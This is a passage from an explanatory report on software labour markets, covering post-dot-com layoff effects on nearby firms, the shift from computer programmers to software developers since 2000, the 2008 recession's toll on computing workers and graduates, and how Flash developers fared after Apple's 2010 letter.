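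They then looked at every other kind of firm in the zones that had a mass tech layoff. They matched each one with up to four firms of the same industry and similar size in zones without one, choosing those closest in age and in the local share of technology jobs. They used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups from five years before the layoffs to three years after. The groups had been growing at similar rates beforehand. Afterwards, employment at the firms near the layoffs rose by 2.5 per cent relative to the others.

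The rise was concentrated in small firms and in firms no more than three years old, which had presumably been unable to match technology companies' pay during the boom. Firms with more than 50 staff showed no clear change. Among the small firms, results differed sharply by size:

| Change relative to similar firms elsewhere | Fewer than 10 staff | 11–50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, within three years | +2.1% | +3.4% |
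| Spending on buildings and equipment, within three years | −15.0% | +18.1% |
| Revenue, over nine years | no clear change | +20.5% |
| Revenue per worker, over nine years | −9.9% | +15.9% |

Bai and colleagues think the smallest of these firms could not afford the equipment and software that made new staff productive at the larger ones. Their evidence is that firms of either size tended to do better if their recruits from technology companies were more skilled, as judged by their earnings history or their years in the industry. However, a well-run firm may both attract better recruits and grow faster, so the recruits' skill may not be the only reason these firms did better. Bai and colleagues also considered whether the smallest firms suffered because laid-off workers nearby were spending less. That should have reduced revenue immediately and hit shops and restaurants hardest, but they found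 little sign of either.

The employment increase looks too large to have come from former tech workers alone. Bai and colleagues calculate that 2.5 per cent amounts to about a million extra jobs. Mann and Luo count roughly 1.05 million high-tech jobs lost nationwide between 2000 and 2004, so former tech workers could account for the increase only if nearly all of them had moved to non-tech firms in these areas. The Sphere Institute's Californian records suggest that far fewer did. Either other people filled many of the new jobs, perhaps because a few skilled recruits helped firms expand, or the affected areas had some other advantage that the matching did not account for.

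Bai and colleagues also followed some individual workers. Of those who left for non-tech firms, the largest group went into services, which range from hotels to law firms. Others went into retail, manufacturing, finance, transport and utilities. Finance hired a notable share of them without growing any faster than it did elsewhere, possibly because banks had been recruiting technical staff all along. The records do not give occupations. A developer who joined a hotel chain might have run its booking system or worked at its front desk, so the study shows which industries people went to but not how many still used their skills.

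The table is even less informative about how moving to a non-tech firm affected workers' pay, because it compares those who moved with people who stayed at a technology firm that had made large cuts.

| | Left for a non-tech firm | Stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 38 | 43 |
| Some college education | 62% | 73% |
| Earnings per quarter before the layoff (2018 dollars) | $9,492 | $17,230 |
| Growth in earnings from the year before the layoff to the year after | 1.8% | 5.3% |

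The figures do not establish that leaving technology reduced people's pay growth by 3.5 points. The leavers had earned little more than half as much as the stayers to begin with, so many of them were probably not developers. The figures exclude anyone who had not found a job by the following year, and they stop too early to show lasting damage. An average can also hide opposite results. If two receptionists gain 20 per cent by moving and a developer loses 30 per cent, their average is a gain of about 3 per cent.

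### Three ways back to work

A developer who lost a job in the dot-com bust could look for the same work at a new employer, take the same skills to another industry, or change occupation.

Those who held out for the same work mainly lost time. A hypothetical developer earning $80,000 who waits 14 months for an equally good job gives up about $93,000 in salary. If she instead takes a job in another industry after two months, at 20 per cent less, she gives up about $13,000 during the search and $16,000 a year from then on. After five years in that job, her losses match the cost of waiting. Waiting therefore pays off only if the gap in pay lasts longer than five years and the better job arrives, as it did for Alex Brodsky but not for Ed Donnelly.

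Sphere's finding that pay losses were often 10 to 30 per cent is still the best guide to how pay changed when people took the same skills to another industry, though it also covers people who changed occupation. Those who kept programming probably lost less than the rest, since their new employers were paying for a skill they already had. Switching to a different programming skill is a separate kind of move, because a developer can do it without changing occupation or industry.

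Workers who changed occupations could lose far more. The interviewee earning $9 an hour would make less than $19,000 a year working full-time, under half of what even the lower-paid people in Lane's study had typically earned before. A programmer who moves into sales gives up the value of years of training and starts over alongside people who never needed it. Some people chose to change occupations and were happier for it, but Ed Donnelly ended up selling garden supplies because nobody would hire him to program.

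## Fewer computer programmers, more software developers: 2000 to the 2020s

Ed Donnelly was looking for work as a computer programmer, an occupation that has never regained the size it had before the dot-com bust. In 2000 the United States had about 700,000 full-time programmers and about as many software developers. By 2019 it had four developers for every programmer.

*Computer Programmers*, a careers guidance page from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, says that programmers write, test and correct code from designs by developers and engineers. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* says that developers find out what users need, design the system and plan how its parts will work together. If a hospital wants patients to book appointments online, for example, the developer asks the clinics how they handle cancellations and decides which records the system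 should keep. The programmer writes the code that offers a cancelled slot to the next patient on the waiting list.

In practice the two jobs overlap. Some developers write all their own code, and some employers expect programmers to help with design. Both jobs usually require a bachelor's degree, but the median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, compared with $100,390 for the median programmer.

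### The count from the household survey

The longest series of figures comes from the Current Population Survey, in which interviewers ask a sample of households about their members' work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* tables cover people with full-time wage or salary jobs.

| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | 707,000 |
| 2003 | 492,000 | 701,000 |
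| 2006 | 540,000 | 799,000 |
| 2010 | 429,000 | 973,000 |
| 2011 (new classification) | 411,000 | 990,000 |
| 2015 | 450,000 | 1,287,000 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | 1,714,000 |
| 2020 (new classification) | 388,000 | series ended |
| 2022 | 422,000 | – |
| 2024 | 325,000 | – |
| 2025 | 352,000 | – |

Between 2000 and 2019 the number of programmers fell by 38 per cent and the number of developers rose by 142 per cent. Three-quarters of the fall in programmers had happened by 2003, during the dot-com bust, when the number of developers hardly changed. The number of programmers then declined slowly and unevenly. The survey shows 47,000 fewer programmers in 2023 than in 2022, another 50,000 fewer in 2024 and 27,000 more in 2025, but small rises and falls like these deserve little weight because part of them is probably chance variation in who was sampled.

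Changes in classification also affect the series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey* explains that officials first coded the 2000–2002 answers under an older scheme and recoded them later. In January 2011 they redefined many occupations, sometimes without changing the title, and did not revise the earlier figures. They introduced another scheme in January 2020, and the bureau's *Corrections to Current Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020* corrected mistakes that came with it. The jumps in the table at 2011 are small, so the new definitions probably had little effect on the trend. The drop of 37,000 programmers in 2020 is harder to interpret, because the new scheme and the pandemic began in the same year.

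The Bureau of Labor Statistics ended its developer series when occupation codes changed in 2020. Unionstats lists separate codes for software developers and for quality assurance analysts and testers under the new scheme. The bureau counted 2,254,000 developers in 2025, but in a broader table that includes part-time and self-employed people, so some of the increase over 2019 comes from counting more kinds of worker.

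### Why 121,200 programmers is a different count

Many articles on the decline of programming give a much lower figure, 121,200 programmers in 2024, which comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections. The Bureau's economists project employment in each industry and then divide it among occupations (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). For the starting year, they rely mainly on employers' reports about their staff and add the self-employed.

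The two sources give very different figures for the same year. The household figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, and the projections' figure for developers from O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

| 2024 | Household survey, everyone employed | Projections |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 334,000 | 121,200 |
| Software developers | 2,077,000 | 1,693,800 |
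| Both | 2,411,000 | 1,815,000 |

The projections count jobs, while the household survey counts each person once, in their main job. This should make the projections' figures higher, so it can't explain why they are lower. A more likely reason is that employers describe the work in one source and household members describe it in the other. A woman whose employer lists her as a software developer may well tell an interviewer that she is a programmer. But the household survey also finds more developers, so confusion between the two titles is only part of the explanation. About 600,000 people whom the survey places in one of these occupations must appear under another occupation in the employers' returns, or not at all.

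The number of programmers in the household survey fell by 24 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and some of that fall may be due to the new classification. Gorelik charts the household series to 2019 but then gives a 2024 figure, 121,200, that is not from that series. A reader who joins the two will wrongly conclude that 71 per cent of programmers' jobs disappeared in those five years.

Fortune (2025) reported that programming employment was at its lowest since 1980, after falling from a peak above 700,000 to about half that. Those numbers match the household survey, but Gorelik also attaches the claim to the 121,200. Even in the household survey, the comparison with 1980 is rough, because the Bureau's detailed occupational series are comparable only back to 2000. Fortune's figure for 1980 is more than 300,000 programmers, well above the 250,000 that the Bureau had forecast in 1974.

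The employers' figures aren't fully comparable over time either. The labour market data company Chmura notes that the employer survey pools three years of answers, so the Bureau had to use a mixture of old and new occupation codes for a time. The survey counted 92,230 programmers in May 2025, not including the self-employed, according to figures republished by the data website Wagedex.

### The official projections

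The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the two occupations to keep diverging. Its latest projections, from August 2026, show the number of developers growing by about 10 per cent, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) puts growth in total employment at 3.5 per cent over the same decade. The latest figure for programmers in the table is from Wagedex.

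| Decade | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–33 | about −10% | +17% |
| 2024–34 | −6% | +16% |
| 2025–35 | −7.3% | +10% |

The outlook for developers worsened noticeably in a year. In its previous edition, the Bureau projected 1,961,400 developers in 2034, which is more than it now expects in 2035. The Bureau expects companies to use AI to automate repetitive programming, which reduces the need for programmers, and to want more software for AI and other automation, which increases the need for developers. This assumes that AI takes over coding much more than design, which may not stay true for ten years.

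A shrinking occupation still has vacancies, because people retire or change occupations. The Bureau expects about 4,400 openings a year for programmers, compared with 106,100 for developers and testers together.

### Did tools take over the coding?

A tool that speeds up coding can eliminate the programmer's job without doing all of the programmer's work. In an invented example, a developer costs $540 a day and a programmer $400. A piece of software takes five days to design and ten to code. A developer who hands the coding to a programmer spends two more days writing down the design and answering questions about it.

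| | Coding takes 10 days | Coding takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developer designs, programmer codes | $7,780 | $5,780 |
| Developer does both | $8,100 | $5,400 |

At first, employing a programmer is cheaper. Once a tool halves the coding time, the two days the developer spends explaining the work to the programmer cost more than the programmer's lower wage saves, so the developer writes the code too. Her paid time rises from seven days to ten, and the programmer's falls from ten days to none.

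The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly attributes the expected decline to automation and to the movement of some of the more skilled programming tasks to developers. It also mentions libraries of ready-made code, and software that runs online and so doesn't need rewriting for each type of computer. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, estimates that output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025, after allowing for price changes. He attributes this partly to tools and methods such as automated testing and cloud computing. Each piece of software therefore needed less labour, though the estimate can't separate time saved on coding from time saved on design.

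The timing doesn't fit so well, because tools improved throughout the two decades but most of the job losses among programmers came in three years. Perhaps employers had put off reorganising during the boom, when they were desperate for staff, and did it once they had to cut costs. Mann and Luo's account of Silicon Valley firms that learned to manage with fewer people would support this.

Pay is weaker evidence. According to Wagedex, programmers' median pay rose by 16 per cent between May 2019 and May 2025, while the typical occupation's rose by 24.5 per cent. Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that a tool that removed only the easy coding should have left scarcer, better-paid specialists. Programmers' slower pay growth suggests that tools also took over some harder work, or that demand for programmers was falling. But low-paid jobs had unusually large raises in those years, so a well-paid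 occupation could lag behind for other reasons.

### Did the work go abroad?

Coding to a written design should be easier to move abroad than interviewing users, because the design can be sent anywhere. Vault, a careers website, lists overseas outsourcing as one cause of the decline in the number of programmers, along with new technology and computer users who write their own programs.

In 2006 a task force of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, estimated in *Globalization and Offshoring of Software* that offshoring would probably eliminate 2 to 3 per cent of American information technology jobs a year over the following decade. The task force warned that the data were poor. It also found that the country had more of these jobs than at the height of the dot-com boom.

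Over ten years, losses at that rate with no new jobs to replace them would total 18 to 26 per cent. The number of programmers in the household survey fell by 25 per cent between 2006 and 2016, which is within that range, but the task force's estimate was for all information technology jobs, and the number of developers rose by 69 per cent in the same decade. For offshoring to explain why the two occupations diverged, it must have affected programmers much more than developers.

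Prasanna Tambe and Lorin Hitt found some evidence that it did. *Now IT's "Personal"* (2012) combined a survey of American firms' offshoring with data on individual employees. Firms that sent information technology work abroad had shifted their American staff towards jobs that involve dealing with people in person, which is roughly how a developer's job differs from a programmer's. However, firms already making this shift may have been the most willing to send coding abroad.

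Offshoring fits the timing better than tools do, since companies were looking for savings in 2001 and 2002 and could hire trained programmers in India at much lower wages. American job counts can't show how much each contributed, because they fall by the same amount whether a tool or a worker in another country takes over a programmer's job.

### Did employers change the titles?

Some of the decline may reflect new job titles rather than changes in the work. If an employer renames 100 programmers "software developers" without changing their work, the statistics may show one occupation shrinking and the other growing. The duties overlap enough to make renaming easy, and the threefold disagreement over the number of programmers in 2024 shows how much the count depends on how people describe a job.

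Renaming programmers as developers can't add to the total number of jobs in the two occupations, which rose 53 per cent, from 1,396,000 full-time employees in 2000 to 2,139,000 in 2019. Even if employers had renamed all 264,000 programming jobs that disappeared, this would account for only about a quarter of the million jobs that developers gained. New titles may have had a larger effect on recruits, since a graduate hired to write code in 2015 was probably called a "developer" from the first day, while one hired in 1995 would have been called a "programmer".

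Renaming programmers as developers is a poor explanation for the years when most of the programmer job losses occurred. Between 2000 and 2003, the survey's count of programmers fell by 197,000, and its count of developers did not rise. Employers could have been renaming programmers in those years only if they were also dismissing about as many developers.

### Did programmers become developers?

Even if the work moved up a level, as Gorelik argues, the people who were programmers in 2000 may not have moved with it.

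In 2025, 71 per cent of software developers were under 45. They were no older than about 20 in 2000, so hardly any of them can have been programmers then. The other 649,000 or so developers, aged 45 or over, include some who were already developers in 2000 and some who came to software later from other work. Newcomers therefore filled most of the developers' jobs that exist today, as they would in any occupation that more than doubled over 25 years. This doesn't mean that the programmers of 2000 failed to become developers, because a great many of them have since reached retirement age.

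| 2025 | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 42.3 | 38.6 |
| Under 35 | 28% | 42% |
| 55 and over | 19% | 12% |

Programmers are older than developers, but many of them entered the occupation after 2000. More than 100,000 are under 35, and the median age of all programmers is almost the same as that of all American workers. If employers had stopped recruiting programmers in 2000, that median would now be well over 50.

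The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that some programmers become developers with experience, while others become systems analysts or managers. It doesn't say how many make each move, and none of the studies that follow individuals shows this either. Neither the Sphere Institute nor Bai and colleagues had data on people's occupations, and Hombert and Matray had only broad occupational categories.

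The household survey could fill part of this gap. Interviewers return to the same addresses after a year, so a researcher could count the people who were programmers at first and developers a year later. But people who only described the same job differently would appear to have changed jobs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that its data contain some coding errors. A year is also too short to follow a career.

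Even a programmer with the right skills would have found it difficult at first to become a developer. The number of developers in full-time jobs was no higher in 2003 than in 2000, and it didn't pass its earlier peak until 2004. A programmer laid off in 2001 was competing with laid-off developers for a fixed number of jobs, and might have been out of the field for three years by the time employers wanted more developers.

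## The 2008 recession: a shock from outside the software industry

By 2007 computer workers had largely recovered from the dot-com bust, and their unemployment rate was slightly lower than at the height of the boom. Then American house prices fell, borrowers stopped repaying their mortgages, and banks that had lost money on those loans cut their lending. The recession that followed lasted from December 2007 to June 2009. Software firms had done little to cause it, but many of their customers ran short of credit and orders.

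### Jobs and unemployment in two downturns

The table covers "computer and mathematical occupations" in the household survey. About 97 per cent of the people in this group work in computing, but they include support staff and network administrators as well as developers.

| Year | Unemployment, computer and mathematical | Unemployment, all workers | Employment, computer and mathematical | Employment, all workers |
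|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.2% | 4.0% | – | – |
| 2002 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 3,117,000 | 136.5 million |
| 2003 | 5.5% | 6.0% | 3,122,000 | 137.7 million |
| 2004 | 4.2% | 5.5% | 3,140,000 | 139.3 million |
| 2007 | 2.1% | 4.6% | 3,441,000 | 146.0 million |
| 2008 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 3,676,000 | 145.4 million |
| 2009 | 5.2% | 9.3% | 3,481,000 | 139.9 million |
| 2010 | 5.2% | 9.6% | 3,531,000 | 139.1 million |
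| 2011 | 4.1% | 8.9% | 3,608,000 | 139.9 million |
| 2012 | 3.6% | 8.1% | 3,816,000 | 142.5 million |

The unemployment rates for 2000 and 2007 come from the Census Bureau's *Unemployment Rates by Industry, 2000 to 2007, and by Sex*. The other unemployment rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed persons by occupation and sex*, editions for 2003, 2004, 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2012. The employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age*, editions for 2003, 2004, 2008, 2009, 2011 and 2012.

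Unemployment among computer workers peaked at about the same level in both downturns, but national unemployment was much higher in the second. Computer workers normally have about half the national unemployment rate. After the dot-com bust, in 2003, their rate was almost the same as everyone else's, but in 2009 it was still little more than half the national rate. Programmers also fared better than the workforce as a whole in 1983, after another recession that began outside software, when 3.1 per cent of them were unemployed and the national rate was 9.9 per cent, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *Unemployment rate, by occupation* (2006).

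Computer workers were still vulnerable, and the number out of work rose from 76,000 in 2007 to 195,000 in 2010. Unemployment in these years never passed 2.3 per cent among lawyers or 2.6 per cent among nurses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Workforce* (2014).

The number of computer jobs lost is less clear. The household survey shows a fall of 5.3 per cent between 2008 and 2009, steeper than the 3.8 per cent fall in all employment. The employer survey shows almost no change. It counted about 3,307,000 jobs in 2008, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and mean wages by major occupational group, May 2009* lists 3,304,000. The household figure had jumped by 235,000 the year before, so chance variation in the sample may explain part of its fall. The employer survey pools three years of answers, so a sudden drop shows up only gradually.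 Even so, it recorded a clear loss in the dot-com bust, from 2.93 million jobs in *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* to 2.77 million in the 2002 edition.

In the household survey, employment in computer and mathematical occupations was 2.6 per cent higher in 2010 than in 2007, while total employment was 4.8 per cent lower. Unemployment in these occupations took longer to recover than it had after the dot-com bust. It had dropped to 2.9 per cent two years after the 2003 peak, but in 2012 it was still 3.6 per cent. By then, employment in these occupations had grown by 375,000 since 2007, but the number of people working or looking for work in them had grown by about 443,000.

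Developers did not get most of the new jobs. The Congressional Research Service's figures, which come from the employer survey, allow a closer look:

| Occupation | 2008 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 394,230 | 316,790 | −20% |
| Software developers, applications | 494,160 | 586,340 | +19% |
| Software developers, systems software | 381,830 | 391,700 | +3% |
| Computer support specialists | 545,520 | 693,610 | +27% |
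| All computer occupations | 3,198,050 | 3,456,500 | +8% |
| All occupations | 135.2 million | 130.3 million | −4% |

Support specialists accounted for more than half of the growth in computer occupations. Programmers and developers together gained fewer than 25,000 jobs, or 1.9 per cent. The Congressional Research Service mentions speculation that employers had simply reclassified some programmers. Reclassification is more plausible than in the dot-com bust, because this time developers gained more jobs than programmers lost. But 4.5 per cent of programmers were unemployed in 2012, compared with 2.8 per cent of developers, so the programmers' difficulties probably went beyond a change of title. Average pay in computer occupations rose by 1.8 per cent a year, barely faster than prices.

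### Where the losses fell

Construction suffered far more than computing. It lost a quarter of its workers between 2007 and 2010, when its unemployment rate reached 20.1 per cent. During the recovery from the dot-com bust, by contrast, construction employment grew from 7.9 million in 2002 to 8.5 million in 2004.

The location of technology job losses also suggests that the trouble came from customers. Roush, in *High-Tech Jobs Evaporate By the Thousands in Detroit and San Francisco*, reports figures from TechAmerica, an industry association:

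| Region | High-tech jobs | Change, 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 95,042 | −16,700 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 394,290 | −16,100 |
| Seattle and Portland | 211,005 | −4,100 |
| Boston, Worcester and Providence | 262,920 | −3,900 |
| San Diego | 110,985 | +500 |

Detroit lost roughly a sixth of its high-tech jobs, while the Bay Area lost about 4 per cent. Detroit's technology employers relied heavily on car makers, two of which, General Motors and Chrysler, went bankrupt in 2009. A developer there could lose her job because people were buying fewer cars, even if her skills were in demand elsewhere.

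Technology regions then recovered faster than their neighbours, the reverse of what had happened after 2001. Nicole Havins of the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the number of jobs in eight large Californian areas in January 2008 and January 2014. It rose by 7 per cent in San Francisco and 6 per cent in San Jose, but fell by 1 per cent in Los Angeles and 4 per cent in Sacramento. Employment in the information sector, which in the Bay Area consists largely of software and internet firms, rose by 31 per cent in San Francisco and 44 per cent in San Jose but fell by a quarter in nearby Oakland.

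Measuring job growth from 2008 makes the Bay Area look better than measuring from 2000 would, because in 2008 the region still had fewer jobs than before the dot-com bust. According to the Center for Jobs' *Economic Tale of Two Regions*, employment there did not pass its 2000 level until 2014. Some of the jobs added after 2008 therefore replaced jobs lost more than a decade earlier.

### Why software recovered sooner

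One reason is that an occupation loses more jobs when staff cuts hit the industries where more of its members work. Suppose 2 per cent of developers work for builders and 30 per cent for software firms. If builders cut a quarter of their staff in every occupation, 0.5 per cent of developers lose their jobs, compared with 7.5 per cent if software firms do the same. In Crane and Soto's terms, the 2008 recession began as an industry shock, and the industries it hit hardest employed few developers.

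The other common explanation is new demand. Apple released the iPhone in 2007 and opened its App Store in 2008, which let small teams sell programs to phone owners worldwide. Cloud computing, in which a company rents computers by the hour over the internet instead of buying them, made it cheaper to start an online business. Both gave companies reasons to commission software they would not have wanted in 2005.

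The evidence for this second explanation is mostly circumstantial. Jobs for application developers grew much faster than jobs for systems developers, but applications include payroll systems as well as phone games. The growth in San Francisco and San Jose is also consistent with the explanation, although it doesn't show which products the new staff worked on. Mandel (2013), in *Rebalancing of the California Economy*, found that job advertisements for computer and mathematical occupations had risen in a year by almost 12 per cent in California's Central Valley and by 3 per cent in the Bay Area. These are early signs of demand spreading beyond the technology centres, but they date from several years after computer employment began to recover.

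Smartphones are not the only possible reason developers found work after the recession. In 2008, companies did not have to cut back after overspending on technology, as they did after 2000. Interest rates also stayed close to zero for years after the crisis, which made it easier for start-ups to raise money. There is no way to test how many developers would have found work without smartphones.

### Job advertisements in the hardest-hit cities

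After a recession, employers may offer the same job titles but ask for different skills. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, examined whether this happened after 2008. They used a database of nearly all vacancies American employers posted online and compared metropolitan areas the recession hit hard with those it hit less hard.

Difference-in-differences can be used here too, as an invented example shows. In 2007, 30 per cent of job advertisements in each of two cities ask for a degree. By 2010 the share is 42 per cent in the city with the worse recession and 35 per cent in the other. The share rose by 5 points even where the recession was mild, so the estimated effect of the more severe recession is the remaining 7 points of the first city's 12-point rise.

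Hershbein and Kahn found that skill requirements rose more in the hard-hit areas, and that the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. In the 2016 version of the study, they report that requirements rose within occupations, so the increase did not come only from more advertisements for skilled occupations. Existing firms raised their requirements, and newer firms with higher requirements replaced older ones.

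Employers still had not relaxed their requirements by the end of 2015, when national unemployment was down to about 5 per cent. If they had raised them only because they had so many applicants, they should have relaxed them as those applicants found work. Hershbein and Kahn also found that requirements rose more in the areas and firms where investment in equipment rose more. The effect was strongest in "routine-cognitive" occupations, which are office jobs that follow set procedures, such as bookkeeping. Pay in those occupations rose relative to pay in others, which is hard to explain if employers were only taking advantage of a surplus of applicants. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up a shift towards machines that do routine tasks and towards more skilled people who work with them. The link with investment supports this, though it doesn't establish that the equipment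 did the work of the people who had left.

A downturn could speed up automation because reorganising an office costs less when there is little business to interrupt. Suppose a new system would save a firm $60,000, but installing it closes the office for a month. The firm's managers would put the project off in a good year, when the closure would lose them $100,000 of profit, but go ahead in a slump, when it would lose them only $40,000. Dutta writes in *Research Spotlight*, a summary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that Hershbein and Kahn lean towards a different mechanism, "Schumpeterian cleansing", named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In this mechanism, hard times close the less productive firms, and the survivors and newcomers are those that already use the newer technology.

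Either mechanism concentrates the harm to workers in a few bad years. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* reports Hershbein and Kahn's warning that many workers' skills can lose their value at once. If the change were more gradual, fewer people would need retraining in any one year, and they would look for work in a healthier job market.

The study is only indirect evidence about developers, since economists usually class programming as non-routine work. But the number of full-time computer programmers in the household survey followed a similar pattern. After falling sharply in the dot-com bust, it rose slightly until 2006, fell by 111,000 between 2006 and 2010, and then rose slightly again. Employers may have put off both automation and offshoring until the years when they had to cut costs.

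### Graduating into a recession

Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so the unemployment rates for computer workers leave out anyone who had never had one, such as new graduates looking for their first. Among Americans in their twenties who had just finished a bachelor's degree, unemployment rose from 9 per cent in 2007 to 17.6 per cent in 2009, according to *Cashier or Consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2014).

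Lisa Kahn, who worked on both this study and the one on job advertisements, estimated in 2010 that white men who graduated at the worst point of the 1981–82 recession earned over 20 per cent less than men who graduated in better years around that time. Part of the gap lasted 15 to 20 years. In 2012, Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found smaller and shorter-lived losses among male graduates in Canada. Those with better grades, from better universities or in harder subjects caught up sooner, mainly by moving to better employers.

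Altonji and colleagues combined seven datasets on Americans who graduated between 1974 and 2011. They compared graduates' earnings over the first 13 years of their careers with the unemployment rate in their part of the country in the year they graduated. A large recession, which they define as a rise of four percentage points in unemployment, reduced the average graduate's earnings by about 10 per cent in the first year. Hourly pay fell by about 4 per cent, and much of the remaining loss came from shorter hours, as graduates were about 5 percentage points less likely to work full-time. Over the first ten years, the loss averaged 1.8 per cent of annual earnings, or about $10,800 in total for someone who would otherwise have averaged $60,000 a year.

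Most of the effects faded within seven years. By contrast, the French graduates who joined the 1990s technology boom started ahead, then fell further behind for more than a decade.

The size of the loss depended on what people had studied. Altonji and colleagues ranked 51 subjects by how much their graduates usually earn:

| Typical pay in the subject | Examples | Approximate loss of earnings in the first year |
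|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above average | Civil engineering, accounting | 5% |
| Average | Journalism, engineering technology | 10% |
| One standard deviation below average | Fitness and nutrition, commercial art | 15% |

Computing graduates are usually well paid, so they probably belonged to the better-protected group. This inference is based on their pay rather than on a separate estimate for computing. The same inference would have been wrong in 2001, when the downturn began in their own industry.

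The 2008 recession hurt graduates more than this pattern would predict. For people who graduated between 2004 and 2011, each percentage point of unemployment reduced earnings two to three times as much as before, and the advantage of the well-paid subjects halved. The published version, *Cashier or consultant?* (Altonji, Kahn and Speer, 2016), attributes part of the change to employers' demand for graduates, which had become more than twice as sensitive to the state of the economy. A computing degree therefore protected graduates less in 2009 than it would have in an earlier recession of the same size.

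### What carries over to automation

Employers resumed hiring developers after 2008 because they could pay for software again and had new uses for it. This recovery, like any recovery from a downturn, is weak evidence of how employers would respond to a labour-saving tool. The arrival of smartphones also does not make it likely that another source of demand will appear the next time developers need one.

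Hershbein and Kahn's findings are more useful for thinking about AI. If employers tend to reorganise in bad times, a tool could spread for several years with few layoffs, then contribute to many at once when a recession comes. Developers would have had little warning from employment figures in the good years, and they would be looking for work just as hiring was weakest.

The studies of graduates apply less well to automation, even though young developers today are also struggling to find first jobs. People who graduated into past recessions caught up largely by moving into better jobs once employers began offering them again. If a tool permanently removes the junior jobs in which developers learn the trade, there is no strong reason to expect the loss to fade in seven years.

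## The end of Adobe Flash: what happened to people whose skill died

The iPhone may well have created work for developers after the 2008 recession, but it also helped to end demand for people who built animations, games and applications with Adobe Flash. Flash appeared in the late 1990s, when most web pages were little more than text and still pictures. According to Quartz, it made video, animation and interactivity common on the web, and the same content worked on any computer or browser. An Adobe report cited in 2008 found that 98 per cent of computers supported it (Fortune, 2017).

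A Flash developer had to learn ActionScript, Flash's own programming language, as well as Adobe's design tools and usually some graphic design. In the 2020 draft of their study of Flash's decline, Horton and Tambe write that this took months or years of sustained effort, even for an experienced programmer. The last user's guide had more than 500 pages, and Adobe's full documentation had nearly 17 million words.

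### Apple's letter

On 29 April 2010 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter, "Thoughts on Flash", explaining why Apple would not allow Flash on its phones and tablets. AppleInsider's *Steve Jobs slams Adobe Flash as unfit for modern era* lists his six complaints, which included poor security, short battery life and bad support for touch screens. Jobs said the reasons were technical, not commercial, but many people thought this was a pretext. A *PC World* journalist pointed out that Apple wanted tight control over iPhone apps and was about to start selling mobile advertising, in competition with Flash adverts.

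People still disagree about how much the letter mattered. Gruber (2017), a writer on Apple, argues that it only explained why Flash was doomed, because the iPhone had never supported Flash. Slashdot's *What Killed Adobe Flash?* quotes a former Flash engineer who thought Adobe gave up on Flash mainly because it cost so much to develop.

For a study of careers, when Flash began to decline matters more than why, and the letter marks a turning point. Questions about Flash on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help, had been growing about as fast as questions about other popular web skills, but they declined after the letter. Not everyone noticed at once, and in August 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* still reported rising demand for Flash developers. In late 2011 developers learned that new versions of Android, the other main phone system, would not support Flash either.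 Adobe announced in July 2017 that it would stop distributing the Flash Player at the end of 2020.

Websites still used games, video and animation, but developers now built them with JavaScript and with HTML5 and CSS3, newer versions of the web's standard languages. Unlike the compiler, this change therefore made one skill obsolete without obviously reducing the hours the work took.

### A market that recorded every hour

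Official statistics count Flash developers together with other programmers and developers, so they can't show what happened to them. Horton and Tambe instead used records from a large website where employers hire freelancers, often for short projects. Employers label each job with the skills it needs, and software records the hours and pay. Before the letter, 1,871 people active on the site had earned money from Flash work.

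Flash openings fell by more than 80 per cent between 2010 and 2015. If the same developers had kept applying for the remaining jobs, each opening would have attracted about five times as many applications, and employers could have offered lower pay. The table compares what one would expect in that case with what Horton and Tambe found.

| | Expected if Flash developers had stayed | Found |
|---|---|---|
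| Applications per Flash opening | much higher | about the same |
| Share of openings filled | higher | no higher |
| Hourly pay for Flash work | lower | about the same |
| Monthly Flash hours per active Flash developer | lower | up from about 40 to nearly 60 |

Developers left Flash about as fast as the work disappeared. Soon after the letter, more people were leaving than arriving, and departures peaked about five months after it, when there was still plenty of Flash work.

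Some developers could still have lost out while average pay stayed steady, if only the best developers stayed or only the hardest jobs remained. One former Flash developer said the remaining projects were more difficult and specialised than before.

### The matched comparison

To deal with this problem, Horton and Tambe followed individuals. They matched 1,397 people who had done some Flash work before the letter with 1,342 who had done none but had similar pay, hours, earnings, applications and time on the site. The Flash group had averaged 829 hours of work and the comparison group 821. Pay and hours had also followed similar trends in both groups before the letter, so they could use difference-in-differences to estimate what happened afterwards.

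Horton and Tambe think competition from Flash developers had little effect on the comparison group. More than 70 per cent of openings drew applicants from only one of the two groups, and over 250,000 people had applied for work on the site by the time of the letter.

| Change after the letter, relative to similar developers | Anyone with some Flash work | Someone who had done only Flash work |
|---|---|---|
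| Hourly pay, for all kinds of work | no change | no fall, perhaps a small rise |
| Hours worked | about 10% fewer | about 20% fewer |
| Applications sent | little change | about 10% more |
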